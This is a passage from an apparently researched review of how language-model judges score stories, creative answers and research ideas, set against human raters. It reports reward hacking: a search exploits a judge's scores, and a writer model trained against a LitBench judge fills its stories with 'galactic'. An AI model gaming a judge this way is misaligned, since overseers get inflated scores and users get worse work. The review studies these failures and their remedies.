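| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% |
| Same example texts in every prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% |
| Same examples, shuffled | 0.696 | 3.50 | 70% |
| Keep only the 100 best texts | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% |
| Keep every text | 0.606 | 3.30 | 73% |

QDAIF was significantly better than all four alternatives by the model's own scoring, but level with the simplest one by human scoring. That simple method repeatedly shows a model three hand-written examples and asks for another text. Readers rated its individual texts slightly higher than QDAIF's. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the model scored all 20 cells and people read only five texts from each run. The human results are also imprecise, because they cover only 15 texts per method. QDAIF did better than the simple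 method on both kinds of story and worse on opinion pieces.

Human and model ratings of quality rose together over most of the range, but among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1, a higher score no longer meant a higher human rating. The researchers suspect reward hacking, but some loss of correlation is expected in such a narrow band, where tiny differences in probability may mean nothing. Stronger support for their suspicion comes from runs where QDAIF started from texts the model had written instead of hand-written examples. The QD scores based on the model's ratings were comparable, but the average human rating fell from 3.9 to 2.2.

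A judge based on embeddings did even worse. It scored an opinion piece by its similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and the highest-scoring texts became near-copies of that phrase. In runs that began with hand-written examples, readers rated the texts it chose 1.7 on average, compared with 3.2 for those chosen by the prompted judge.

### Why agreement can fail at the top

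Goodhart's law predicts this kind of failure, which can happen even with an accurate judge. Suppose a model scores 1,000 stories out of ten and gives 990 of them the same score a careful reader would, never higher than 9. The other ten are poor stories that get a 10 because they contain a certain phrase. The model is right 99% of the time, but the ten stories it scores highest are all bad. A random sample of stories would barely reveal the problem. A search would keep those ten and use them as examples for new texts, so the phrase would spread.

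Such phrases exist for recent models. Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, took a plain description of a man walking in the rain and added more and more technical jargon, bodily references and film-noir atmosphere. AFP's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 rated nearly meaningless versions highly for literary quality. Few writers would submit such sentences, but a search could reach them by small steps if the score rose along the way.

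A second difficulty, which affects even ordinary texts, is that a grid compares only texts in the same cell. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how this kind of comparison affects a judge's accuracy. GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

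The reason is that some prompts get better answers than others, whoever is answering. A judge that recognises this will have a higher overall correlation, but it won't be any better at choosing between answers to the same prompt. For example, a judge that rates hymns above limericks may agree with people overall and still pick the wrong limerick. GPT-5 also gave many answers identical scores. When Landesberg asked it to choose between two answers, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, compared with 21% when it scored the same answers separately. The sample included some easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which inflated both figures. These were general chat answers, but the result suggests that QDAIF might work better if the judge compared each new text with the one it would replace.

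Training the judge on human preferences is another possible remedy. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum, using upvotes to determine which story in each pair readers preferred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge that had only been prompted, picked the preferred story 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on another 43,827 pairs reached 78%.

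Despite that improvement, a language model could still learn to exploit the judge. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used one of the trained LitBench judges to reward a language model for its stories. The judge's scores kept rising over 200 training steps, but the model's score on a separate automated benchmark of creative writing peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

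Training a writer changes the model itself, whereas QDAIF changes only the examples in the model's prompt, so the problem may develop more slowly in a grid. But the categories would not necessarily prevent it, since a galactic romance and a galactic horror story would occupy different cells. Baldo and colleagues had some success with another remedy, in which a second language model checked every five steps for suspicious patterns in the stories that the judge favoured and wrote penalties for them. The writer then finished at 60.5 on the benchmark and received a lower score from the original judge.

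### Newer tests of judges on stories

Researchers now use QDAIF as a baseline. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) describes a newer method with a QD score of 63.3 on creative writing, compared with 44.8 for QDAIF. These scores are only as meaningful as the judgements behind them, and later research supports the model's choice of category more than its quality ratings.

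In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), annotators labelled 100 stories for genre, style and tone, and for basic requirements such as completeness and following the prompt. The model judge agreed with the annotators 89.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. On genre, style and tone, the model matched the combined human label slightly more often than the annotators matched each other, though combined labels are easier to match than individual ones.

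It is harder to predict whether people would enjoy a text. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), 14 prompted models predicted human preferences between pieces of writing with an average accuracy of 53.9%, and models trained on preferences averaged 58.2%. Both are well below the LitBench figures, so a judge's accuracy depends heavily on which texts it compares. Accuracy also varied by genre, with OpenAI's o3 right 72% of the time on poetry and 21.7% on scripts. If such a judge chose which texts to keep in a grid arranged by genre, the writing would improve in some cells and get worse in others.

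Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people to rate 200 stories on 11 qualities, including novelty, surprise and overall creativity. Half of the stories came from the Reddit forum and half from five recent language models. The judge was Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers gave it a definition of each quality but did not train it on human ratings.

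On the human-written stories, the model's creativity ratings had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.23 with people's. Without ties, this would mean that the model and people put about 62% of story pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.01 for surprise and highest, at 0.31, for elaboration (richness of detail). The human averages were noisy, with about two ratings per story, so even a good judge would probably have had a modest correlation.

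Llama gave all 100 machine-written stories the maximum of 5 for creativity, originality and value, a result that noise cannot explain. People gave the same stories an average of 3.27 for creativity, which was not significantly different from the 3.16 they gave human-written stories. Tutone and colleagues call Llama's scoring a self-preference bias, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it is better described as a preference for machine writing in general.

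A grid that used these ratings would stop improving almost at once, because the first story in each cell would get a 5 and no later story could beat it. QDAIF's probability scores avoid such ties by making very fine distinctions between good texts, but human readers did not share those distinctions. Llama 3.3 is no longer a leading model, and a stronger judge might use more of the scale.

### When longer answers look more original

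Llama's creativity ratings were most closely related to its ratings for elaboration, while people's were more closely related to novelty and surprise. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in the alternate uses task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a common object. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,813 suggested uses for a shoe or a fork, 3,548 from GPT-4o and the rest from 81 psychology students.

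Two trained people rated the originality of every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of three automatic judges. Two of these judges, OCSAI and CLAUS, are language models trained on tens of thousands of human ratings of such answers. The third, GPT-4o, had no such training and received the same instructions as the human raters. The researchers then cut each answer down to its core idea, so that a shoe filled with sand, pebbles and a tiny rake might become "portable Zen garden", and had the automatic judges score it again.

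| Judge | Text scored | GPT-4o's answers | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Full answer | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| OCSAI | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 3.10 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| GPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |

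People ranked GPT-4o's answers between the two student groups' answers. All three automatic judges ranked them first when scoring full answers, but behind the more creative students' answers when scoring only core ideas, although OCSAI's difference was too small to be conclusive. Training on human ratings therefore did not remove the preference for elaborate answers, though the shift was much larger for GPT-4o. A search guided by such a judge could raise its scores by adding detail to the same idea.

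The comparison with students needs care because each judge's own scores determined which students counted as more creative, so the groups differed from judge to judge. People also never rated the shortened answers, and might have marked them down too. Domanti and colleagues mention an earlier study in which OCSAI still preferred machine answers after the same shortening, so elaboration may not be the whole explanation.

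OCSAI's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59 for the students' answers but only 0.28 for all answers together. A judge that works on human answers may thus be less reliable on the machine answers that a system like QDAIF produces. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, tested this more directly with college admissions essays, alternate uses and solutions to a personal problem. They used embeddings to measure how far each answer lay outside the common clusters of ideas, then compared this distance with automatic creativity scores.

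Among human answers, more unusual ideas got higher creativity scores, with standardised slopes between 0.45 and 0.67 on the three tasks. A slope of 0.5 means that an answer one standard deviation more unusual scores half a standard deviation higher. Among answers from GPT-5-mini, the slopes were 0.05 for essays, 0.11 for problem solving and −0.11 for alternate uses. Moon and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced GPT-5-mini with 66 other models on one alternate-uses question. CLAUS, which is trained on human ratings, gave higher scores to more unusual human answers but not to more unusual machine answers.

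## Research ideas: how closely model judges agree with scientists

Novelty might be easier for a language model to judge in a research idea than in a story, because the idea can be compared with a written record of what people already know. Several systems that automatically propose research ideas rely on such a judge to pick the best ones. In 2026, researchers compared these judges with scientists and got conflicting results. Some found that the models agreed weakly with scientists or had opposite preferences, while others found a model that agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

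### Hypotheses judged by the authors of the papers

The largest comparison, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses about their own research. It started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted the background and the open question from each paper, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. Another 26 models then proposed hypotheses, and each author received five that differed as much as possible. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

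The authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. For novelty, 1 meant the hypothesis only rephrased the background, 5 meant it was new but expected, and 9 meant it followed an unconventional line of reasoning. Three models from 2025 received the same instructions: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before it answers. The model with web search did best, but no model's ratings correlated with the authors' above 0.35 on any of the three qualities.

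Measures that don't rely on a model's verdict did no better. Bao and colleagues collected 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which the same author had rated one more novel than the other. Neither the embedding distance between a hypothesis and its background nor the rarity of its word combinations identified the more novel one much better than chance. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, had almost no correlation with the authors' novelty ratings, although four models gave very similar perplexity scores.

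The three judges also placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the authors gave weak ones low ratings. Encouraging the judges to use 1 and 9 increased the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points. Because the judges had to answer in whole numbers, hypotheses that the authors rated differently often got the same score. A narrow range doesn't by itself lower a correlation, since a judge allowed to give fractional scores could rank every hypothesis correctly using only scores between 6 and 7.

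The effect is clearest in the pairs, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores identified the more novel hypothesis only 30% of the time. This is below the 50% expected from guessing because ties count as errors. A judge that tied on 40% of pairs and guessed on the rest would also get 30%. When Bao and colleagues made the models choose between the two hypotheses directly, Gemini rose to 53% and o4-mini Deep Research rose from 43% to 61%, although the choices also shifted with the wording of the question. In a search, score compression also means that a rule such as "keep everything above 5" would let almost every candidate into the archive.

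In a separate test on 5,000 papers, the judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the human-written ones in the papers. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the human ones 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The two kinds scored about the same on feasibility and probability. The scientists rated only AI hypotheses, so their ratings cannot show whether the novelty gap is an error.

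Part of the gap may be real, because the generating models were instructed to be creative and reach beyond existing knowledge, while the scientists had written hypotheses that they meant to test. The comparison may also have been unfair to the scientists, because the scale measures departure from a background taken from the introduction to their own paper, and introductions usually lead up to a hypothesis. Bao and colleagues filtered out backgrounds with sentences that closely resembled the scientists' hypotheses, but two annotators still found hints of the hypotheses' direction in 8% and 18% of a sample.

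A model trained on the scientists' ratings, based on Alibaba's small Qwen3-14B, did better than the prompted judges. It identified the more novel of two hypotheses 62% to 63% of the time in each field, and a version trained only on biology reached 69% there. Bao and colleagues note that this exceeds the 61% agreement between peer reviewers on pairs of conference submissions. But comparing other people's finished papers is a different task, so 61% is not the limit for this one. The result shows that some of the scientists' taste can be predicted from the text and that the prompted judges missed it.

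### Questions that imitate a research gap

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) studied research questions rather than complete ideas, because judging a complete idea requires assessing its method as well as its novelty. A language model reconstructed the questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. Other models then read the earlier work each paper built on, looked for gaps in it and wrote five questions of their own.

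Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored each question from 0 to 3 on originality, whether it addressed a gap, and non-obviousness. A question scores 0 for non-obviousness if it is the standard next experiment that any reader would propose, and 3 if it takes a striking angle that the background papers do not hint at. For 50 of the papers, two experts in the field used the same scale to compare the reconstructed question with the best of five questions from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which.

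| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Paper's question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts reached the same verdict on 60% of the pairs and the two models on 52%. Agreement between an expert and a model ranged from 22% to 40%.

Expert 1 usually chose the paper's question and Gemini usually chose GPT-5.5's. If both had chosen at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 19% of pairs, so their actual agreement of 22% is hardly better than chance. The experts agreed on 60% of pairs, compared with 49% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.21 between the experts, 0.09 between the models, and 0.03 to 0.06 between an expert and a model.

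The low agreement therefore mostly reflects opposite overall preferences. The models favoured machine-written questions and the experts favoured the ones from papers, although Expert 2's split of 28 to 19 could easily be due to chance. On individual pairs, even the experts agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance.

The design may also exaggerate the contrast. GPT-5.5 had five attempts for each reference question, and elsewhere in the study the judges' own scores determined which of the five was best. If the same was true here, the experts read questions selected for high model scores, and some disagreement would be expected even if the judges' errors were random. The same selection occurs in an open-ended search, where people see what the judge has accepted.

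The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the structure of a research gap without being original, and stayed too close to the background papers. A gap is something that earlier work leaves unanswered, unresolved or untested, and a model can easily produce one mechanically. For example, if a paper tests a translation method only on short sentences, asking whether it also works on long ones identifies a real omission, but almost any reader could have asked that.

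The instructions encouraged questions of this kind. The generating models were told to find gaps and write questions that would close them, and the judges were told to count as gaps any little-studied conditions, unjustified assumptions and limitations mentioned in passing. GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.98 out of 3 for addressing a gap, compared with 1.98 for the questions from papers. The judges scored non-obviousness separately, but they may have scored a gap as unexpected when it was only well formed.

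Sinhahajari and colleagues then had the same judges score how closely each question depended on a particular background paper. Both models scored the GPT-5.5 question as more dependent in most of the 50 pairs. The researchers conclude that experts' views of non-obviousness are strongly related to breadth, but the evidence is weak. Choosing the less dependent question matched Expert 1's verdict in 72% or 76% of pairs, depending on the model, and Expert 2's in 46% or 50%. Always choosing the paper's question would have matched both experts more often, in 78% of pairs for Expert 1 and 56% for Expert 2.

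A further experiment suggests that narrowness is only part of the problem. With a looser generation prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions that it scored as no more dependent on the background than those from papers. Experts agreed that the new questions were broader, but they still found the papers' questions less obvious in 62% and 56% of cases. The looser prompt addressed the experts' complaint but lowered Gemini's originality score for its own questions from 2.39 to 1.90. A judge based on embeddings would not have helped either, because the papers' questions were closer to the background than the generated ones.

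### A stronger judge that matches the experts

In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a newer model. InsightPro is a database that condenses 256,227 papers on AI into short findings and open problems, which AI agents use to develop research ideas. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to compare the resulting ideas with those of other systems, so they needed to know whether such judges could be trusted.

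Three experts rated 72 ideas, one from each of six systems in each of 12 fields of AI research, without knowing which system had produced them. They scored each idea on six qualities: contribution beyond the closest earlier work, importance of the problem, soundness of the argument, novelty of the thinking, novelty relative to the literature, and overall quality of the proposal. Five models scored the same ideas.

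Averaged over the six qualities, the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, while the weakest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43. Astra agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness. Stronger models agreed more with the experts. This is the best evidence in these studies that stronger models are better judges of ideas, because all five models were compared with the same experts on the same ideas. Opus 5.5 was not among the five, so its agreement with the experts is unknown.

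The small lead of 0.59 over 0.57 means little, because with 72 ideas, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.59 on a single quality runs from about 0.4 to 0.7. Liu and colleagues also do not say whether they compared Astra with each expert separately or with the experts' average. If they used the average, which is easier to match, a fourth expert similar to the other three would probably reach about 0.67, somewhat higher than Astra.

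A larger limitation is that Astra also generated all 72 ideas. If it had scored every idea one point too high, the correlation would be the same, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. The sample included no human-written ideas, so it could not show the kind of preference that Sinhahajari and colleagues found. A judge can rank machine-written ideas much as experts do and still place all of them above human ones.

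A smaller test in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with the average ratings of three PhD students. The 20 ideas were about natural language processing, the students' own field. The novelty ratings used a five-point scale from RINoBench, a benchmark for judging research ideas. The rank correlation between model and student ratings was 0.68 for novelty relative to the eight papers the generating model had read, 0.50 for novelty relative to papers found by web search, and 0.31 for quality.

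That order makes sense, since comparing an idea with a short list of papers is a more clearly defined task than deciding whether it is good. But 20 ideas are too few to establish the order. The 95% confidence interval around the middle figure runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

### Do models prefer their own ideas?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output, or similar text, higher than people would. A high score for its own output doesn't prove self-preference, because that output may be better. A more informative test has two models judge each other's ideas as well as their own. If one set of ideas is better, both judges should prefer it.

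Liu and colleagues published the scores needed for this test, though they do not discuss self-preference. They ran their multi-agent system once with Astra and once with Opus 5.5 as the generator, and both models judged both sets of ideas.

| Quality scored | Astra judging Astra's ideas | Astra judging Opus's ideas | Opus judging Astra's ideas | Opus judging Opus's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 3.93 | 3.28 | 3.65 | 3.87 |
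| Importance | 4.18 | 4.13 | 3.26 | 3.43 |
| Contribution | 3.41 | 3.34 | 3.02 | 3.11 |
| Novelty of the thinking | 4.00 | 3.98 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

Each model scored its own ideas higher than the other's on all four qualities. The gap was large only for soundness, where Astra scored its own ideas 0.65 points higher than Opus's, and Opus scored its own 0.22 points higher than Astra's. The differences in novelty were small, and in the single-agent version of the system Astra rated Opus's ideas slightly more novel than its own.

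A model can favour its own proposals without recognising that it wrote them. It may apply the same standard of a sound argument when it writes as when it judges, in which case its own proposals will meet that standard. Expert ratings of both sets of ideas would show which judge was closer to human opinion, but the experts in this study rated only Astra's.

Self-preference cannot explain why the judges preferred GPT-5.5's research questions, since neither judge was GPT-5.5. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had even written the final wording of the questions reconstructed from papers. In side-by-side scoring of the whole collection, Gemini rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the paper's in 79.3% of cases, and rated Gemini's own best question as less obvious than the paper's in 69.7%.

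The two judges in that study can be cross-checked in the same way as above. Gemini's questions had a win rate 5.8 percentage points higher than DeepSeek's when Gemini judged, and 3.3 points higher when DeepSeek judged, so self-preference accounts for a few points at most. The stronger effect resembles Llama's general preference for machine-written stories. Using a judge from a different company would reduce self-preference but not necessarily the stronger effect.

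### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things, and some of their results are compatible.

| Study | Human raters | What novelty was relative to | What the main statistic compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Authors of the source papers | The paper's background | AI ideas with other AI ideas |
| Sinhahajari and colleagues | Two experts in the field | Earlier papers | AI questions with questions from papers |
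| Liu and colleagues | Three experts | The literature, or no fixed reference | AI ideas with other AI ideas |
| Wang and colleagues | Three PhD students in the field | Eight supplied papers, or papers found online | AI ideas with other AI ideas |

Experts and models had opposite preferences when they compared machine-written questions with questions from published papers. None of the other studies had people make this comparison. Nobody has run the same test with Astra, so it is unknown whether it would also prefer the machine-written questions.

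Bao's and Liu's groups both ranked AI ideas against each other, so something else must explain the gap between 0.35 and 0.59. One possible explanation is the strength of the judge, since Astra scored 0.16 higher than Qwen3.8-27B in Liu's experiment. But even Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.43, higher than any judge in the survey of authors. Qwen3.8-27B may be better than the 2025 models, or the ideas in Liu's experiment may have been easier to judge.

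Liu's ideas may have been easier to judge than Bao's. Bao's hypotheses were typically one to three sentences long, while Liu's were fuller proposals from six systems, which the researchers did not rewrite in a common format. Experts and models could both have favored the systems that wrote more complete proposals, which would raise the correlation even if they did not agree about the ideas themselves.

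Another of Liu's experiments shows that presentation affects such scores. The team expanded the multi-agent system's short idea summaries into detailed plans while keeping the core idea fixed. Averaged over the two judges, soundness rose from 3.79 to 4.08 and novelty relative to the literature rose from 58.6 to 61.3 out of 100, but the contribution score did not increase. Because the writing stage allowed further literature searches, the added detail may not be the only cause of the increases.

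The authors in Bao's survey also knew things that no outside judge could, such as which ideas they had already considered and probably which approaches had failed in their own laboratories. The ideas they had already considered affected their ratings. When a hypothesis was 0.1 closer to the author's own on an embedding measure of similarity, the author rated it about 0.3 points lower for novelty, but higher for feasibility and probability. Giving the judges the authors' hypotheses helped in most settings, but it made o4-mini Deep Research less accurate on novelty.

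Individual ratings are also noisy. The scores of the peer reviewers mentioned earlier correlated at 0.41. If two authors would agree about as well, even a judge that predicted the average expert's opinion perfectly would correlate with individual authors at only about 0.64. The survey's 0.35 is low compared with 0.64, but less so than compared with 1.

Liu and colleagues report that Astra matched the experts on novelty as well as on the average of six qualities, so averaging does not seem to have hidden a failure to judge novelty. Sample size is a more serious concern. The favourable results come from 72 ideas in one study and 20 in the other, with three raters each, whereas the survey that found weak agreement is large enough to rule out chance as the reason.

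### What a stronger model could and could not change

Some of these disagreements come from limits in the models. A better judge could make finer distinctions and use more of the scale, which would remove many of the ties in Bao's survey. It could also know more of the literature and notice when an apparently new idea already exists. The judge with web search did relatively well, which suggests that such knowledge helps. Since a small model could learn part of the scientists' taste from their ratings, a more capable one might recognise a routine follow-up question, as the experts did, without special training.

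Other disagreements arise because novelty has several meanings. A hypothesis can be new relative to a paper's introduction, old relative to the wider literature, and already familiar to the author rating it. A judge can only rate the kind of novelty its users choose. The two experts also disagreed on research questions in 40% of cases, and even a stronger model cannot match both in those cases.

Whether an idea is worth pursuing depends even more on the person. In Bao's survey, scientists' willingness to work on a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as much on its probability of being true as on its novelty. More highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, even though they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. Even a model that predicted every novelty rating correctly would often choose different ideas from the ones these scientists wanted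 to work on.

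## Research ideas: how the judge's instructions change the verdict

Systems that automate research often use a judge's novelty verdict to choose which ideas to test in experiments, so the judge can discard an idea before any person sees it. The verdict can depend heavily on how the system's designers word the question.

### The AI Scientist's novelty check

The AI Scientist, developed by the company Sakana AI with several universities, automates machine learning research from the idea to the finished paper. In the first version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), a language model reads the ideas it has already proposed, adds a new one, and rates it from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. These ratings appear to have no further effect, according to *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), but a separate novelty check can reject the idea.

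*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions for this check, which include "Be a harsh critic for novelty". The model searches the literature database Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds and reads the ten best matches each time. If it finds a paper that overlaps significantly with the idea, it calls the idea not novel and the system discards it.

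The check approved most ideas. In the 2024 experiments, four models each ran the system on three research topics. Each run produced 51 or 52 ideas, and the model approved between 31 and 51 of them. Each model judged its own ideas, so the counts can't show which model was more original. In the independent test, the check approved all ten generated ideas and both ideas the system started from. Several were well known, including micro-batching, an established training technique. The testers suspect that the check matches keywords instead of comparing ideas.

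*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) moved the literature search into proposal writing. The model can look up related papers while it refines an idea, but it never gives a separate verdict, so one bad verdict can no longer eliminate a good idea. According to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a person then chooses which proposal to run.

### The same ideas under different rules

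Liu and colleagues (not the team behind InsightPro) tested the novelty checks of several research systems on the same ideas, nearly always with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. They disguised 95 recent papers as new proposals, four times each, and gave each check a small pool of papers to compare them with. A good check should reject a disguised paper when the original is in the pool and accept it when the original is missing. It should also accept 400 machine-generated ideas that no earlier paper seemed to cover and that researchers later carried out, at least in part.

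| Novelty check | Rejects an idea if | Disguised papers rejected, out of 380 | Rejected with the original missing | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | A paper overlaps significantly, or ten rounds pass without a decision | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist-v2, with a verdict added for the test | The model decides against it after reflection | 362 | 117 | 39% |
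| CoI-Agent | A paper describes nearly the same idea | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| Filter by Si and colleagues | Any of the five closest papers has the same problem and approach | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| ResearchAgent, with a cut-off added for the test | The model rates its originality 3 or lower out of 5 | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |

All five checks caught most of the disguised papers, but depending on the check, they also rejected between 4% and 98.5% of the ideas that researchers later carried out. Since the same model judged every idea, the variation must come from the instructions, the papers the model read, and the rule for turning its answers into a decision. Some of the rejections may have been correct, because Claude Opus 4.6 labeled these ideas by comparing each with only the eight nearest earlier papers and could have missed other relevant papers.

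Even a judge that made no mistakes would keep different ideas under different rules. The first AI Scientist rejects an idea that overlaps with a known paper. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) contains a different instruction, under which an idea can resemble earlier work and still be novel if its mechanism differs in a concrete and substantive way, while a vague idea isn't novel just because nothing resembles it. As an illustration, suppose a flawless judge applies each rule to the same 100 ideas.

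| Type of idea | Number | Overlap rule | Mechanism rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mechanism, no similar paper | 20 | Keep | Keep |
| New mechanism, similar paper exists | 15 | Drop | Keep |
| Vague, no similar paper | 25 | Keep | Drop |
| No new mechanism, similar paper exists | 40 | Drop | Drop |
| Total kept | | 45 | 35 |

Both rules are reasonable, but only 20 ideas pass both. The mechanism rule would block more than half of the experiments that the overlap rule allows. A real judge's mistakes could make the two sets of accepted ideas differ even more.

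### An experiment that changes one thing at a time

That comparison can't isolate the effect of wording because its checks differ in several ways at once. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* describes a more controlled experiment. To find ideas of known novelty, the researchers used reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality.

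A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. A paper counted as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected it with a rating in the bottom tenth. These criteria produced 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The judges read only the abstracts, from which Opus 4.6 had removed experimental results.

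The researchers built two data sets that both contain the 154 novel abstracts. The human-written set adds the 145 less novel abstracts. The mixed set instead adds 154 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one attempt each, given only the name of a research area.

Six models judged the ideas in both sets. In the pointwise test, they decided whether a single idea was novel enough for a top conference, and the researchers took the majority of three answers. In the pairwise test, they chose the more novel of two ideas from the same area. The researchers asked about each pair six times, three times in each order, and recorded an even split as a tie.

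The pairwise score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the idea labelled novel, so a tie counts as a failure. The pointwise score, macro-F1, is the average of two F1 scores, one for novel ideas and one for the rest. For either class, F1 = 2c/(2c + e), where c is the number of ideas the judge correctly put in that class and e is the total number of ideas it misclassified. A judge that called all 299 human-written ideas novel would score 68% on the novel class and 0% on the other, so its macro-F1 would be 34%.

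The reference instructions give the model the role of a senior conference reviewer, define novelty, and warn against crediting trivial contributions. With those instructions, the judges scored as follows (in percent).

| Judge | Pointwise, human-written | Pointwise, mixed | Pairwise, human-written | Pairwise, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 39.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 63.0 |
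| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 82.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 83.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 77.9 |

Five of the six judges did worse on mixed pairs, in which one idea was machine-written. Sonnet 4.5 fell below 50% partly because it tied on 35% of them. If each tie counted as half a success, it would have scored 57.1%.

### Removing the warning

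In one variation, the researchers kept the definition of novelty but deleted three paragraphs of caution, including a warning that combining common methods is usually not novel. On the human-written set, Opus 4.6's pointwise score fell by 6.7 points to 73.9%, while GPT-5.4's rose by 10.0 points to 76.6%. The deletion moved GPT-5.4 from well behind Opus 4.6 to slightly ahead of it.

The likely reason is that the two models started with different standards. The published F1 scores imply that, under the reference instructions, GPT-5.4 accepted 69 of the 154 novel ideas and 10 of the 145 less novel ones, while Opus 4.6 accepted 128 of the novel ideas and 32 of the less novel ones. GPT-5.4 was too strict, so a more lenient prompt could correct it. The same prompt would have made Opus 4.6 accept too many of the less novel ideas.

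When the definition of novelty was removed along with the warnings, GPT-5.4 instead scored 5.2 points below its reference score, while Opus 4.6 scored about the same as before. Perhaps the definition gives a strict judge more reasons to accept an idea, because it lists several ways an idea can be novel. These effects would have been hard to predict without testing each model.

### Asking what reviewers thought

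The largest changes came from three short prompts for comparing pairs of ideas. The first states that reviewers for a top conference judged one idea novel and the other not, and asks which was judged novel. The second leaves out the reviewers and asks which idea is novel. The third mentions the reviewers again but asks which idea they judged more novel. The pairwise scores on the mixed set are given below as percentages. Those for the three short prompts are calculated from the published accuracy and tie rates.

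| Judge | Reference | "Which was judged novel?" | "Which is novel?" | "Which was judged more novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6 | 60.4 | 36.4 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.0 | 92.2 | 58.4 | 60.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4 | 100.0 | 72.7 | 78.6 |
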